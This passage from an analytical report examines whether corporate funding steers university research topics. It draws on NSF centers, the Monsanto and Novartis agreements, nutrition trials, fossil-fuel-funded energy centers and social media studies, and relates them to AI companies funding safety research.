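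This is some of the most direct evidence of redirection in any of the older programs, and it suggests that university research changed direction more than company research did. But the companies may not have pushed for the change, since only 11 percent of the university scientists said the company had taken the lead in starting the project, while 37 percent said they had done so themselves. Most of the pairs already knew each other. University scientists' topics changed more when the two sides were in contact more often during the project, so conversation may change a scientist's interests more than a formal right does.

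The survey had no comparison group, and these projects had no board or vote. At a center with 11 members, a professor may have much less contact with any one company.

### Do students with company money feel less free?

In *Unintended consequences of cooperative research*, Behrens and Gray (2001) compared students whose research was sponsored by industry, by government or by no outside organization. They looked mainly at the "climate for academic freedom", meaning how free students felt in their research. They found little sign that students with industry sponsors felt less free than students with government sponsors.

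That is reassuring about how companies treat students, but it only partly answers the worry about steering, because a student can feel entirely free while choosing from a short list. Suppose a professor offers a new student three projects, all of which a center's members voted for. The student picks one without interference and truthfully reports a good climate, even though the members decided what the student could choose from.

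The comparison with government funding is also hard to interpret because federal agencies have their own priorities. Similar answers from company-funded and government-funded students could mean that neither funder restricts students much, or that both do. Finding out whether companies change the mix of topics would require comparing what the students studied. Students who want a career in industry may also seek out labs with company money, and if so, they wouldn't feel restricted by the sponsor's preferences.

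Both researchers were also on the team that evaluated NSF's centers. This gave them unusually good knowledge of cooperative research, but their connection to the program is a reason to want a similar study from someone outside it.

Professors gave different answers. In Blumenthal's 1996 survey, those with research ties to industry were twice as likely as others to say they had considered commercial value when choosing topics, according to UC Davis' *Do Funding Sources Shape Research, Stifle Communication?*. Both findings can be true because a professor usually picks the general subject before a student arrives.

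In a later study, Olena Leonchuk and colleagues compared PhD students inside and outside the centers to learn how much students benefit from them, matching the students by gender, area of study, immigration status, grades and age (NC State University, 2017). A similar comparison of thesis topics would be a better test of whether companies steer students' research than asking students how free they feel, as long as it also matched students on their interests before they joined.

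### Does pooling cancel out company interests?

A center with many members is usually safer from any one company than a center with a single sponsor. Whether it is safer from companies in general depends on how much the members have in common. Suppose each company's interest in a topic, on some numerical scale, is s + e, where s is the part that all members share and e is particular to that company. With n members, the average interest is:

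average = s + (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) ÷ n

If the members' particular interests are independent and typically about 10 points in either direction, their average across n members is typically about 10 ÷ √n, or about 3 points with 11 members. But the interest they share, s, doesn't shrink as members are added. If every member would prefer that nobody studied a topic, and s is −20, it stays at −20 with 11 members or with 100.

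A center's members can have similar interests, as they do at CITeR. Its 2024 bylaws list 27 members. Twelve are government bodies, including the National Security Agency and two divisions of the FBI, and many of the other 15 sell identification technology. The members disagree about many things, and voting probably keeps any one vendor from controlling the center's research. But nearly all of them make or use identification technology, so a proposal to study whether police should stop using face recognition would have few natural supporters, even if many more vendors and agencies joined.

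Voting can also amplify one member's interest in a project if that member cares about it much more than the others do. A full member of CITeR has 50 votes, and the bylaws don't limit how many can go to one project. If there were ten full members and ten proposals, and nine members spread their votes evenly, each proposal would get 45 votes. The tenth member could then put all 50 of its votes on its favorite, which would win with 95. That company's preference would have decided the result, but this may well comply with NSF's rule because the company wouldn't have funded the project alone.

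The same method could protect an unpopular topic. NSF encourages centers to recruit mainly from the private sector, but nonprofits can join, and CRAIG is open to them. A civil rights group that paid $50,000 would have 2 votes out of 24 if the other 11 members were all full members. Those 2 votes wouldn't be enough to win a majority vote for a study of discrimination by insurers' AI systems, but they might be enough under a system like CITeR's if the insurers spread their votes widely and the directors let the proposal reach the meeting.

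## Drug and crop-science companies in university biology

At most of the National Science Foundation's centers, a company is one voter among many. Drug and crop-science companies have also signed large agreements in which a single company shared control only with the university. If company money changes what academics study, the change should be easiest to find under these agreements.

Agreements of that kind are unusual. NIH's *Panel Report of the Forum on Sponsored Research Agreements* (1994) describes a review of 375 agreements between companies and research institutions. In 331 (88 percent), the company paid for a specific project that typically involved one or two scientists. The other 44 covered a major part of an institution or everything it produced. The outside panel that wrote the report, which included professors, lawyers and company executives, thought institutions were generally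 doing a good job of limiting companies' influence on the direction of research. But the panel based this view on talks, hypothetical cases and two days of discussion, rather than a count of research topics. It advised extra scrutiny for agreements that covered whole departments or exceeded $5 million a year.

Two of these large agreements are well documented. One was between Monsanto and Washington University in St. Louis, and the other between the Swiss company Novartis and the University of California, Berkeley.

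| | Monsanto and Washington University, 1982 | Novartis and Berkeley, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Money over five years | $23.5 million | $25 million |
| Research covered | Proteins and peptides that affect how cells work | Unrestricted research in one department |
| Committee | Four university members, four from Monsanto | Three university members, two from Novartis |
| Company's license rights | Exclusive licenses on inventions it alone had paid for | First right to negotiate for about a third of the department's inventions |

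### Monsanto and Washington University

Washington University's contract with Monsanto limited the research to "proteins and peptides which modulate cellular function", a category that includes insulin and many other hormones (Washington University, 1982). The university already had substantial staff and laboratories in this field, and Monsanto was doing its own research there and planned to expand it. Like Torc at Stanford, Monsanto went to researchers who were already working on the subject it wanted studied.

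An eight-member committee chose the projects. It first identified a field of interest, and the program's director then asked professors for proposals in that field. A project needed five votes and each side had four, so neither side could approve a project alone, but either could block one by voting together. BP and the academics had the same balance at the Energy Biosciences Institute. Monsanto could also reject a new director on reasonable grounds and suspend its payments if the university failed to find an acceptable one within a month.

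The contract required the committee to look for projects in which the university was a scientific leader and Monsanto had "a meaningful interest". These criteria selected professors who already led a field that interested Monsanto, and excluded both leaders in other fields and beginners who wanted to enter Monsanto's field.

Monsanto and the university also agreed in advance on how the mix of work would change. "Exploratory" projects dealt with basic scientific questions, while "specialty" projects were applied research in which Monsanto saw a more immediate commercial use. The contract set a budget for each type, before adjustments for inflation.

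| Contract year | Exploratory | Specialty | Exploratory share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982-83 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | 50% |
| 1983-84 | $1.6 million | $2.2 million | 42% |
| 1984-85 | $1.7 million | $3.0 million | 36% |
| 1985-86 | $1.8 million | $3.8 million | 32% |
| 1986-87 | $1.9 million | $4.5 million | 30% |

Basic research would fall from half of the program to less than a third, but its budget would grow every year, so a professor doing exploratory work would have had no reason to complain of a cut. The committee could move up to 10 percent of a year's money between categories only if all eight members agreed, so any Monsanto representative could have blocked a shift back toward basic research.

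Monsanto could also influence the work in less formal ways. The university had to make the program's scientists available to consult with Monsanto's scientists, and give visiting Monsanto scientists temporary offices. In Johnson and Tornatzky's survey of paired projects, university scientists reported larger changes of topic when the two sides were in contact more often. If the program ended after five years, Monsanto could choose which unfinished projects to fund for up to two more years.

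The contract required a review in the third year and every two years after that. At least four scientists from outside both institutions were to assess the program's direction and its effect on the university and the company. Their report could have been excellent evidence, but it was confidential. It went to the committee, the university's chancellor and Monsanto's chief executive, and there seems to be no public version.

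Without that report, the contract is good evidence of what the two sides intended but weak evidence of what happened. Professors in the program could have used their other grants to do more basic research, offsetting some of the planned shift. Some may also have welcomed the chance to do applied work that government reviewers would have turned down.

### Novartis and the Berkeley plant biologists

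Berkeley initiated its partnership with Novartis. In April 1998 the university launched an auction to find a corporate partner for a broad alliance in plant genomics, the study of plants' complete sets of genes, according to *Novartis*, a Stanford business school case study (Eaton 2004). Novartis had just set up its own plant genomics institute and wanted to start basic research quickly. Berkeley had therefore chosen the general field before any company signed, although it may have done so partly because companies would pay for it.

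In the National Research Council's *Research Teams and Partnerships* (1999), a chapter on the agreement gives some of the university's reasons, including a shortage of research funding and the growing importance of four or five huge international corporations in agricultural genomics. These companies had information that professors lacked. The agreement let professors search Novartis's private genomic databases from terminals in their department if they signed a confidentiality agreement.

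These databases might have steered the research more than the committee did. Being able to look up genes in a company's database makes some questions much easier for a professor to study than others, even without a committee decision. An AI company that gives outside researchers special access to its models could affect safety research in a similar way.

Novartis paid $5 million a year to Berkeley's Department of Plant and Microbial Biology, where professors competed for the money. Times Higher Education's *$25 million way to go* describes it as funding for unrestricted research, awarded by three representatives of Berkeley and two of Novartis. If a simple majority was enough, the Berkeley representatives could outvote Novartis whenever all three agreed. Novartis had less formal control over projects than Monsanto did.

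Novartis had broader rights to the results. The university kept its patents, but Novartis got the first chance to negotiate licenses on a share of the department's inventions, including those other funders had paid for, unless a funder had explicitly ruled this out. Rudy and Ten Eyck (2006), in *Institutional and/versus commercial media coverage*, explain that this share was supposed to match the company's share of the department's research funding. In 1998 the Los Angeles Times' *Spotlight* put the share at 30 to 40 percent.

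Novartis also had the right to review work by graduate students and postdoctoral researchers before publication. *University Bargains with Students' Rights* (Kreeger) reports that nobody had consulted the students about this, but that many of them said the company had not interfered with their publications or slowed their work.

### What the Michigan State review found about research direction

Berkeley's Academic Senate, which represents the faculty, asked for an outside evaluation when the university announced the deal. Ten researchers from Michigan State University spent more than two years on it and finished a 188-page report in 2004. Blumenstyk (2004) described the findings in the Chronicle of Higher Education and interviewed the team's leader, the sociologist Lawrence Busch.

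Critics had warned that the agreement would compromise professors' independence and skew their priorities. Busch said that "none of the worst fears came to pass", and neither did the greatest hopes. The team found no egregious wrongdoing in the research itself.

The department's research funding rose during the agreement. But funding also rose at another Berkeley biology department and at a plant biology department at Michigan State, so the team could not attribute the increase to Novartis. A study of steering needs the same kind of comparison for research topics. Robert Spear, a public health professor and former leader of the Academic Senate, wished the team had looked harder at whether the agreement skewed professors' priorities.

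Berkeley sought patents on 20 of the department's inventions during the agreement, and ten came at least partly from research the company had supported. Berkeley's provost, Paul Gray, said that company money made up 27 percent of the department's sponsored research budget. About a quarter of the funding therefore contributed to half of these inventions, which might mean the company's money went to more practical work, though "at least partly" could include inventions funded mostly by someone else.

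Syngenta, which took over the agreement after Novartis split off its agricultural business, was interested in six of the inventions and licensed none. This suggests that the company had not turned the department toward its own products, though its plans had also changed by then. It decided not to renew the agreement, and people at Berkeley presumed that resistance to biotech crops outside the United States had led it to scale back.

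Novartis is unlikely to have pushed professors into projects they didn't want, since the review team spent two years interviewing people and would probably have heard about it. The review provides much weaker evidence about whether there were subtler changes, such as a professor choosing the more marketable of two interesting genes.

### Tenure and reputation

The team reached a firmer conclusion about Ignacio Chapela, an assistant professor of microbial ecology and outspoken critic of the agreement, whom Berkeley denied tenure in late 2003. The team took no position on whether he deserved tenure, but had "little doubt" that the relationship with Novartis was a factor in the denial. They traced the problem to a potential conflict of interest among administrators, and the published accounts don't suggest that Novartis asked for anything. Berkeley reversed the decision in 2005.

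Tenure decisions can change which subjects a university studies even when everyone already there keeps studying what they like. A professor who gets tenure may work on a subject for another 30 years and train students in it. If administrators are less willing to keep a sponsor's critics, the subjects those critics study will lose people. One disputed case doesn't show a general pattern at Berkeley.

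The deal also hurt the department's reputation. Busch said it gave the impression that the department was "on the dole". Spear thought it had compromised the department's standing as an honest source of information. The team advised universities to avoid similar agreements, mostly for reasons like these rather than because it had found distorted research.

### The fields that the college favored

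Andrew Paul Gutierrez and Miguel Altieri, who were professors of agroecology at Berkeley, responded to the review in *Reflections on the Berkeley-Novartis report* (2004). They accepted its finding that the agreement had little direct effect on the university as a whole, but made an exception for their own college, Natural Resources. They argued that private money had influenced which fields the college kept. It had closed its Division of Biological Control, which studied ways to control pests with their natural enemies, and had used salaries freed up when professors of applied agriculture retired to hire people in biotechnology.

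They also pointed out that none of Novartis's $25 million paid for research on the ecological effects of transgenic crops, which contain genes transferred from other organisms, as one would expect if the money went to a department of molecular biologists. The people most likely to propose research on ecological risk worked elsewhere in the college, so Novartis didn't have to reject such a proposal.

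The Daily Bruin (2000) reported on a hearing of the California Senate's Natural Resources Committee, whose chair, Hayden, worried about how company partnerships could affect independent research. The article also quoted the view that public universities are traditionally where independent risk assessment takes place. In AI safety, the closest equivalent is testing deployed or soon-to-be-released models for dangerous abilities. A company could expand a university's research on building reliable systems and leave the university with nobody to do those tests.

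The timing makes it hard to blame Novartis for the decline of biological control. Rudy and Ten Eyck, who had both worked on the Michigan State review, trace the conflict to the decades after the Second World War, when Berkeley's entomologists spent much of their time testing pesticides for chemical companies. By the late 1960s, pests were becoming resistant, Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* had appeared, and farm workers were campaigning against pesticides. Younger researchers in the department rejected the testing work and turned to biological control. Their division helped create agroecology and integrated pest management, two of the foundations of organic farming.

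In the 1980s and 1990s, the college merged entomology, biological control and several other departments into a catch-all department, and concentrated molecular research in Plant and Microbial Biology, which Novartis later funded. Rudy and Ten Eyck write that researchers committed to agroecology felt a sense of crisis before the Novartis agreement.

This history suggests that Novartis mostly selected a department that the college had already built up. Gutierrez and Altieri conceded that the same outcomes might have occurred without the deal. Their argument is stronger as a claim about company money in general. A college may favor a field because it expects companies to fund it later. The change in topics would then come before the money, and a study that began when the sponsor arrived would miss it.

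Gutierrez and Altieri also had a stake in the outcome, since their own field was losing posts. They could still be right, and they were well placed to notice the change. Counting professors by field at Berkeley and at similar agricultural colleges from the 1970s on would test their argument. If biological control shrank at the same pace everywhere, local company money was probably not the reason.

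Supporters of the agreement tended to think their critics objected to genetically modified crops, but the critics said they cared mainly about companies' growing role in public science. The dean arranged for the college to recover an unusually large share of the overhead on the Novartis money and promised to use that share for everyone's benefit. This made matters worse because some professors and students in other departments then felt that outsiders would see them as compromised by a deal they had not helped to negotiate.

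### A review of 36 studies

Evidence from other fields shows more clearly that companies fund different topics than other funders do. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarizes a review of this evidence led by Alice Fabbri, a researcher at the university. Her team searched three large databases of research papers up to September 2017, checked the reference lists of the studies it found and asked experts for others. It accepted studies from any field if they collected evidence on how company sponsorship affected the choice of research questions. It excluded editorials and studies that looked only at methods or results. At least two people screened each study independently, and the final review included 36 studies.

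| Type of study | Number | Main finding | How far it concerns universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of topics by funder | 19 | Companies favor products, processes and activities they can sell | Partly, because it groups studies by who paid and not by where the researchers worked |
| Analysis of internal company documents | 7 | Companies promoted topics that supported their policy positions or protected them from lawsuits | Indirectly, through companies' efforts to involve outside researchers |
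| Surveys and interviews | 10 | Company funding went along with a move toward applied research | Most directly, because researchers described their own experience |

The 19 comparisons are the largest group and the hardest to apply to universities. Drug companies are expected to test their own drugs, and their trials don't stop a professor from studying something else. Even when an academic leads a trial, the sponsor may have chosen the question. The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) describes a workshop where Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, reported on interviews with academics who had led company-funded drug trials. Of those interviewed, 92 percent said the sponsor had been involved in designing the study.

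These comparisons also look at each study once, so they can't separate redirection from selection.

The surveys and interviews are consistent with Blumenthal's survey of life scientists. But researchers' opinions about what role companies should play tended to depend on whether they took company money themselves, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on their accounts.

### Nutrients and whole diets

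Some nutrition topics suit companies better than others. A food company can add fiber to a cereal or take sugar out of a yogurt and sell the result, but it can't sell a habit of eating more vegetables and less processed food.

Fabbri, Chartres and colleagues (2017), in *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*, classified 213 randomized trials of nutritional treatments for obesity. They took the trials from 17 Cochrane Reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical evidence. Of the trials with food-industry sponsors, 66.7 percent tested changes to specific nutrients.

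Other funders did little to fill the gap. Across all 213 trials, 44.2 percent tested a change in nutrients as part of a lower-calorie diet, 11.3 percent tested particular foods, and 0.9 percent, or about two trials, tested a whole pattern of eating. Hardly any trials examined how processed the food was, whoever funded them. Nutrients are easier to measure and control in a trial than whole diets, so part of the imbalance probably comes from how scientists prefer to work.

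The study's abstract also states that 33.1 percent of industry-funded trials dealt with eating behavior, compared with 66.9 percent of the others. These figures can't be right as worded. Even with rounding, a group needs at least 118 trials to produce either percentage, so the two groups would total at least 236 trials, but the study had only 213. Since the percentages add up to 100, they more likely divide the behavior trials by who paid for them. If so, companies paid for about a third of the behavior trials, which doesn't show whether they avoided the subject.

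A later study by Fabbri's group, the one in which 40 percent of projects dealt with physical inactivity, is more relevant to universities because it looked at academic research sponsored by food companies. Of the companies it considered, only Coca-Cola and a cocoa research center run by Mars had published enough detail to analyze, so the result may not hold for companies that disclose less. *How food companies shape the nutrition research agenda*, published by Cambridge University Press, acknowledges that it may be self-evident that companies sponsor research in line with their interests.

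How much this matters depends on how much of the field's research companies fund. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* reports food-industry involvement in 13.4 percent of 2018 articles in the leading nutrition journals. *The Journal of Nutrition* had the highest rate, 28.3 percent. Even if every article with industry involvement would otherwise have been about something else, the direct effect on any topic's share of all the articles could not exceed 13.4 percentage points. The indirect effect could be larger if other researchers follow up on the questions companies raise.

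### One company or many members

The Monsanto and Novartis agreements gave those companies more control than an ordinary membership does. Monsanto's representatives could block any project by voting together, and Novartis held two of five committee seats. A member of Stanford's Center for AI Safety has no vote on projects, and a full member of a typical National Science Foundation center has one or two votes among many. A two-year investigation found no professor whom Novartis had forced to change topic, so such pressure is unlikely to be common in programs that give each company less power.

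But a center with few members may depend on them as much as the Berkeley department depended on Novartis. Company money was 27 percent of that department's sponsored research, and membership fees might pay for about a quarter of the students at Stanford's safety center. In this respect the safety center is closer to a one-company agreement than to a center with 27 members. The lesson from the tenure dispute also applies more to a small program, because administrators have more reason to worry about losing a sponsor when there are only two or three.

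Single-company agreements are weaker evidence of what happens when member companies disagree. Monsanto wanted research on one family of molecules and could write that into the contract. Companies with different products have to compromise, and they may settle on general problems that also interest professors. For example, the members of Purdue's center for drug manufacturing shared an interest in keeping medicines from crystallizing, a problem that also has scientific value.

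Having more companies sponsor research doesn't help when they all want to avoid the same question. Five tobacco companies funded the Center for Indoor Air Research. According to Bero's account in the National Academies proceedings, most of its projects went through peer review, and none of those focused on secondhand smoke. They examined subjects such as whether carpets give off harmful gases and whether an office plant improves the air. The projects on secondhand smoke skipped peer review, weren't published in the scientific literature and were used as evidence in court cases.

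Bero calls this "distracting research". The five companies competed for the same smokers, but none would have gained from a good study of how secondhand smoke affects people.

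## Research on a sponsor's own product: natural gas and social media

Natural gas companies fund university research on natural gas, and social media companies fund research on social media. Unlike most of the chip consortium's research, this work can threaten the sponsor, because evidence that leaking gas warms the climate or that a platform harms teenagers can lead to regulation or lost sales. Of the older cases, these two fields are therefore the most similar to an AI developer funding safety research on its own models.

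### Gas companies with a seat on the board

Companies that paid $250,000 a year to join the Stanford Natural Gas Initiative, an affiliate program, had permanent seats on a board that helped set research priorities. The Stanford Daily reported that in 2019 the board also recommended projects for seed funding (small grants for early work). The other membership levels were $75,000 and $35,000 a year, and most companies paid $75,000.

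A leaflet from the Stanford Natural Gas Initiative lists five top-level members: BPX Energy, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil, Schlumberger and Shell. It also lists ten companies and trade groups at the middle level and three at the lowest. If those ten each paid $75,000, the fees came to about $2.1 million a year, nearly three times the estimate for Stanford's Center for AI Safety. The five top-level members, which were entitled to board seats, would have provided about 59 percent of that.

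Stanford lets faculty choose research topics, so the board could presumably only advise. True Sustainability School's campaign page, *Fossil Fuel Entanglements in the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability*, still argues that the board seats conflict with the university's promise of independent research. Stanford appointed a committee to review these programs in February 2024, after students made recommendations about fossil fuel companies, according to the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Industrial Affiliates Programs*. The programs largely followed university rules, according to a headline on the Stanford Natural Gas Initiative's *Events* page. However, board members' advice can gradually change what a program funds without breaking any rules.

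Energy companies have paid far more at MIT. The table shows the MIT Energy Initiative's 2007 fees (MIT Energy Club, 2007) alongside members' current rights.

| Program and level | Annual fee | Part in choosing research |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford gas program, top | $250,000 | Board seat, with a say on priorities and seed projects |
| Stanford gas program, middle | $75,000 | No permanent board seat |
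| MIT, Founding | $5 million (2007) | Board seat, with a say on overall direction and seed projects |
| MIT, Sustaining | $1 million (2007) | Same as Founding |
| MIT, Future Energy Systems Center | Not listed | Helps shape that center's research agenda |

ExxonMobil joined at the founding price of $25 million over five years. General Electric became a Sustaining member for $1.5 million a year and was to "play an active role" in research priorities, according to MIT News.

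MIT's board has less influence than its membership suggests. According to the MIT Energy Initiative, the board serves as the program committee for the seed fund, but that fund is small. The initiative's *External Advisory Board Briefing Book* (2025) reports that it launched 69 projects worth about $22 million in fiscal 2025. Seven were new seed projects, which received a little over $1.2 million, or about 6 percent of the total. Companies can influence research more directly by sponsoring their own projects. The initiative's *Membership* page also lists issuing a call for proposals as a benefit.

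MIT's staff arrange meetings between members and professors, learn which topics interest the members, and start projects where they find "a match between capabilities and member interest". This process selects professors whose skills fit members' interests, but it may also redirect some of them, because a project can suit a professor's skills without being what the professor had planned to do next.

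Companies that sponsor CEESA, an energy research center at the University of Texas, have seats on a committee that recommends how to divide the center's budget among broad research areas. Charter members get one seat and founding members get two, according to CEESA's *Industrial Affiliates Program (IAP)*. If the center published the committee's recommendations alongside its actual budgets, outsiders could see how often it follows them.

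### What the energy companies paid for

The projects don't look like advocacy for gas. Electric power received $9.16 million, about 42 percent of MIT's total in fiscal 2025. The energy company Eni paid for work on metals for fusion reactors, and Shell paid for a study of where microplastics accumulate. One project at the MIT Energy Initiative's Future Energy Systems Center examined the role of gas in a low-carbon electricity system, and another examined how leaking hydrogen would affect the climate.

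Stanford researchers also studied a harm from gas itself. In a 2022 newsletter, Boness, the managing director of Stanford's gas program, described a team that was working with twenty companies in the Arizona desert to test ways to detect methane. Methane is the main component of natural gas and a powerful greenhouse gas. Membership fees may not have paid for the tests, because according to the Stanford Natural Gas Initiative, the program's research also draws on other grants, contracts and gifts.

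A gas company that fixes a leak can keep selling gas, and has more of it to sell. Research on replacing gas is a harder test of what a sponsor will tolerate. MIT's Future Energy Systems Center supported a study that found electrifying home heating could reduce emissions and costs. The center has 36 members from many industries, including utilities, carmakers and energy producers. An electric utility gains from that finding and a gas producer may lose, so a center is probably more willing to study a product's replacement when some of its members would sell the replacement. In AI safety, companies that buy AI systems could play a similar role in a center that also has AI developers as members.

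*A tale of two discourses* (Ceccon, Dordi and Stephens, 2026) reports that scholars and activists increasingly argue that fossil fuel money steers research toward technologies such as carbon capture and away from phasing out fossil fuels. It compares 50 news articles with 39 university policy documents, so it shows how people discuss the money rather than what researchers study. Other evidence is scarce. A review of around 14,000 articles about conflicts of interest, bias and research funding found seven that discussed fossil fuels, according to Inside Climate News' *Fossil Fuel Funding Is 'Embedded' Across Academia*.

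### Do centers with fossil fuel money favor gas?

The best-known measurement comes from Almond, Du and Papp (2022), in *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*. They studied reports from 26 university energy centers in the United States, Britain and Canada. They classified the centers by how much they depended on fossil fuel companies for funding, using whatever the centers disclosed about their main donors.

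They then used VADER to score 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned particular energy sources. VADER is a program that looks up words in a list of positive and negative terms and combines them into a number from −1 to +1. Centers that depended heavily on fossil fuel companies wrote more positively about natural gas than about renewable sources such as wind and hydropower. They were as positive about gas as the American Gas Association, an industry group. The less dependent centers wrote more positively about solar and hydropower than about gas. Fossil-funded centers also wrote more positively when they mentioned their own funders by name.

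Jason Bordoff and Geoffrey Heal of Columbia University dispute this result. Bordoff works at Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, one of three centers that Almond and colleagues identified as receiving particularly large oil and gas donations. In *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* (Bordoff and Heal, 2025), they point out that VADER scores the overall sentiment of a sentence, not its attitude to gas. It gave "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas" a score of 0.735, which is strongly positive.

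They also used ChatGPT to assess the attitude toward gas in each of the 1,556 passages about gas in their own center's reports.

| Attitude toward gas | VADER | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 68% | 24% |
| Neutral | 16% | 65% |
| Negative | 16% | 11% |

About a third of the passages were scraps of tables, footnotes and page headers rather than proper sentences. VADER rated almost 80 percent of these scraps as positive. Removing them would not change the result much, because about 62 percent of the remaining passages would still count as positive.

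A more serious problem is that VADER also gave positive scores to plain facts, such as that roughly half of buildings use natural gas for heating. The only favorable-sounding word in that statement is "natural". If VADER counts it as positive, every mention of natural gas gets a higher score than a mention of wind or hydropower, which would undermine comparisons between gas and renewables at the same center.

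The word would raise every center's score, so it would not explain why some centers sound more positive about gas than others. Bordoff and Heal ran ChatGPT only on Columbia's passages, so they have shown that VADER is unreliable on those passages, but not that a better tool would eliminate the gap between the two groups of centers.

Bordoff and Heal attribute the gap to subject matter. Columbia's center writes about energy markets and geopolitics, including Russian gas exports, while many of the comparison centers concentrate on climate and sustainability. Their shorter *Comments on Almond et al* (Bordoff and Heal, 2025) argues that this difference in focus has nothing to do with funding. That may be true at Columbia, where company money comes as general-use gifts, according to their *Response to Nature Climate Change Study* (Bordoff and Heal, 2025). But a company could also prefer to support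 a center because it studies gas markets rather than the harm that gas does. If Bordoff and Heal's explanation is right, the center's language is not biased, though company money could still have expanded one kind of energy research.

They also object that Almond and colleagues played down results that didn't fit. The less dependent centers were more favorable toward oil than the fossil-funded ones, and they rated gas above wind. Both results complicate the simple explanation that funders get praise for what they sell.

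Even a perfect measure of tone would not show which topics a center studies. If one center published 80 reports on gas and 20 on solar power, and another published 20 on gas and 80 on solar, both would get the same tone score as long as they wrote in neutral language.

The same reports could also help show whether funding changes which topics centers study. Columbia's 87 reports contain about 18 passages each that mention natural gas. Counting such passages at every center, before and after each funder arrived, would roughly show whether attention to gas rose with funding. This would be difficult because many centers published nothing about their funders, and information on the size and timing of donations was even scarcer. Between 2009 and 2020, only 23 percent of reports from the MIT, Columbia and Stanford centers explicitly acknowledged their funding.

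### Company ties in social media research

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, did look at topics. They collected 295 articles on social media by 1,210 authors from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals, and searched for industry ties in three steps:

1. They looked up each author in OpenAlex, a public database of research papers, and in company announcements of grants and fellowships.
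2. They recorded any year in which the author received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, worked for one of them, or collaborated with its employees. They checked every funding and employment tie by hand against another source.
3. They counted an article as tied if at least one author had a connection recent enough for the journal's disclosure rules, which reach back three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

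By this measure, 49 percent of the articles had ties that the authors could have disclosed, but a reader could have identified a tie from the article itself in only 20 percent. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42 percent had ties.

The true share could be higher, because companies don't announce every payment. When the researchers checked the CVs of academics who had edited these articles, only 14 percent of the years of company funding listed there also appeared in the public records. But the definition of a tie is broad, and the most common kind was past collaboration. An article about Facebook could count because one of its eight authors had recently written a paper with someone at Microsoft. The 49 percent figure includes any article with an author who had industry contacts, whether or not a company paid for the article.

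The team identified topics by grouping articles that cite many of the same sources. This produced five groups of 31 to 82 articles: misinformation sharing, platform dynamics, mental health, social network analysis and political behavior. If ties were unrelated to topic, about half of the articles in each group should have had them. Mental health, social network analysis and political behavior fit that expectation. Ties were more common than expected in work on misinformation sharing, which often tests how people share false headlines. They were sparse in work on platform dynamics, which includes the structure of networks and is more likely to reveal harms caused by the platform itself.

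There were also nearly twice as many articles on misinformation sharing as on platform dynamics. As a hypothetical example of how much of that difference could come from industry, suppose there are 80 misinformation articles, 60 percent of them with industry ties, and 40 platform articles, 30 percent of them with ties. Removing the tied articles leaves 32 on misinformation and 28 on platforms, so the ratio falls from 2 to 1 to almost even. This calculation assumes that none of the tied articles would have been written without the companies. If all of them would have been written anyway, the companies had no effect on the ratio.

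### What could explain the pattern

Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether company ties changed what scientists chose to study or whether companies supported scientists who already shared their priorities. Their figures on individual authors seem to fit the second explanation better. The 10 percent of authors with the most industry support had 79 percent of it, counted in years of funding or collaboration with each company. That resembles the philosophers' model, in which a company backs a few suitable scientists and leaves them alone. Authors with six or more of these articles almost always had a company tie, but that may be because companies seek out scientists who are already prominent.

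Team size could produce part of the pattern without any steering. An article counts as tied if at least one author has a tie, so articles by larger teams are more likely to count. If 15 percent of authors in every field had ties, spread at random, 28 percent of two-author articles would count as tied, compared with 62 percent of six-author articles. Psychologists running experiments on false headlines may work in larger teams than people who model networks. The paper's main text doesn't mention an adjustment for team size.

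Companies could also influence topics through the people who judge articles. In the study, 35 percent of the articles with an academic editor had one with recent industry ties. Editors decide which work appears in the most visible journals, which affects what younger researchers try next. The study does not test whether these editors preferred some topics to others.

The paper came out as a preprint in January 2026, and there seems to be no formal reply to it. Outsiders will find it hard to check because the researchers didn't release their data, saying that readers could identify individual scientists. Before publishing the count, the team had already argued in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) that industry manipulation of research on information technology was "already well underway". Its members also disclose industry contacts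 of their own. Jevin West was senior personnel on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018, though he received no money for the work, and Microsoft has funded the center that he and Carl Bergstrom belong to.

Bak-Coleman has called on journals to audit their published social media research and correct undisclosed conflicts, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026). An audit would give a better count of industry ties, but it would not show whether those ties changed what anyone studied.

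### Who controls the data

A platform can influence which topics researchers study without paying anyone, by deciding what data they can see. In the mid-2010s most platforms gave academics extensive data through automated interfaces. They restricted this access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misuse of Facebook users' data. Meta later closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers relied on, and X told some researchers to delete all the data they held or pay $42,000 a month, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount in their 2025 essay.

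The data that platforms shared mostly covered what users posted and responded to. Researchers learned little about what users saw and had no company tools for testing how a platform's algorithms chose it. A psychologist doesn't need Meta's help to show volunteers false headlines and ask which ones they would share, but nobody outside Meta can run an experiment on its ranking system unless Meta agrees. This difference could make research on users grow faster than research on platform design even if companies gave no grants.

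Companies can also limit what researchers study within a project they support. In a collaboration between Meta and the Center for Open Science, four labs will receive data about teenage users but may not request the specific content those teenagers saw. Meta's own research had found that "eating disorder adjacent content" made up 10.5 percent of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3 percent for other teenagers. The four labs therefore can't use the shared data to study whether that content does harm.

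An earlier collaboration, on the 2020 US election, gave academics unusual access, but Meta had to approve every experimental design. The independent observer called this "independence by permission". It later emerged that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content around the time of the research. A team led from the University of Massachusetts Amherst argued that changes to Facebook's algorithm had probably produced the results of one study in *Science*. According to the ADM+S Centre, the study's authors acknowledged that their results "might have been different" if Facebook had changed its algorithm in another way, but maintained that the findings were sound. In a separate published exchange, *Reply to González-Bailón et al* argues that academics who rely on a platform's own categories and classifiers produce findings that others can't replicate.

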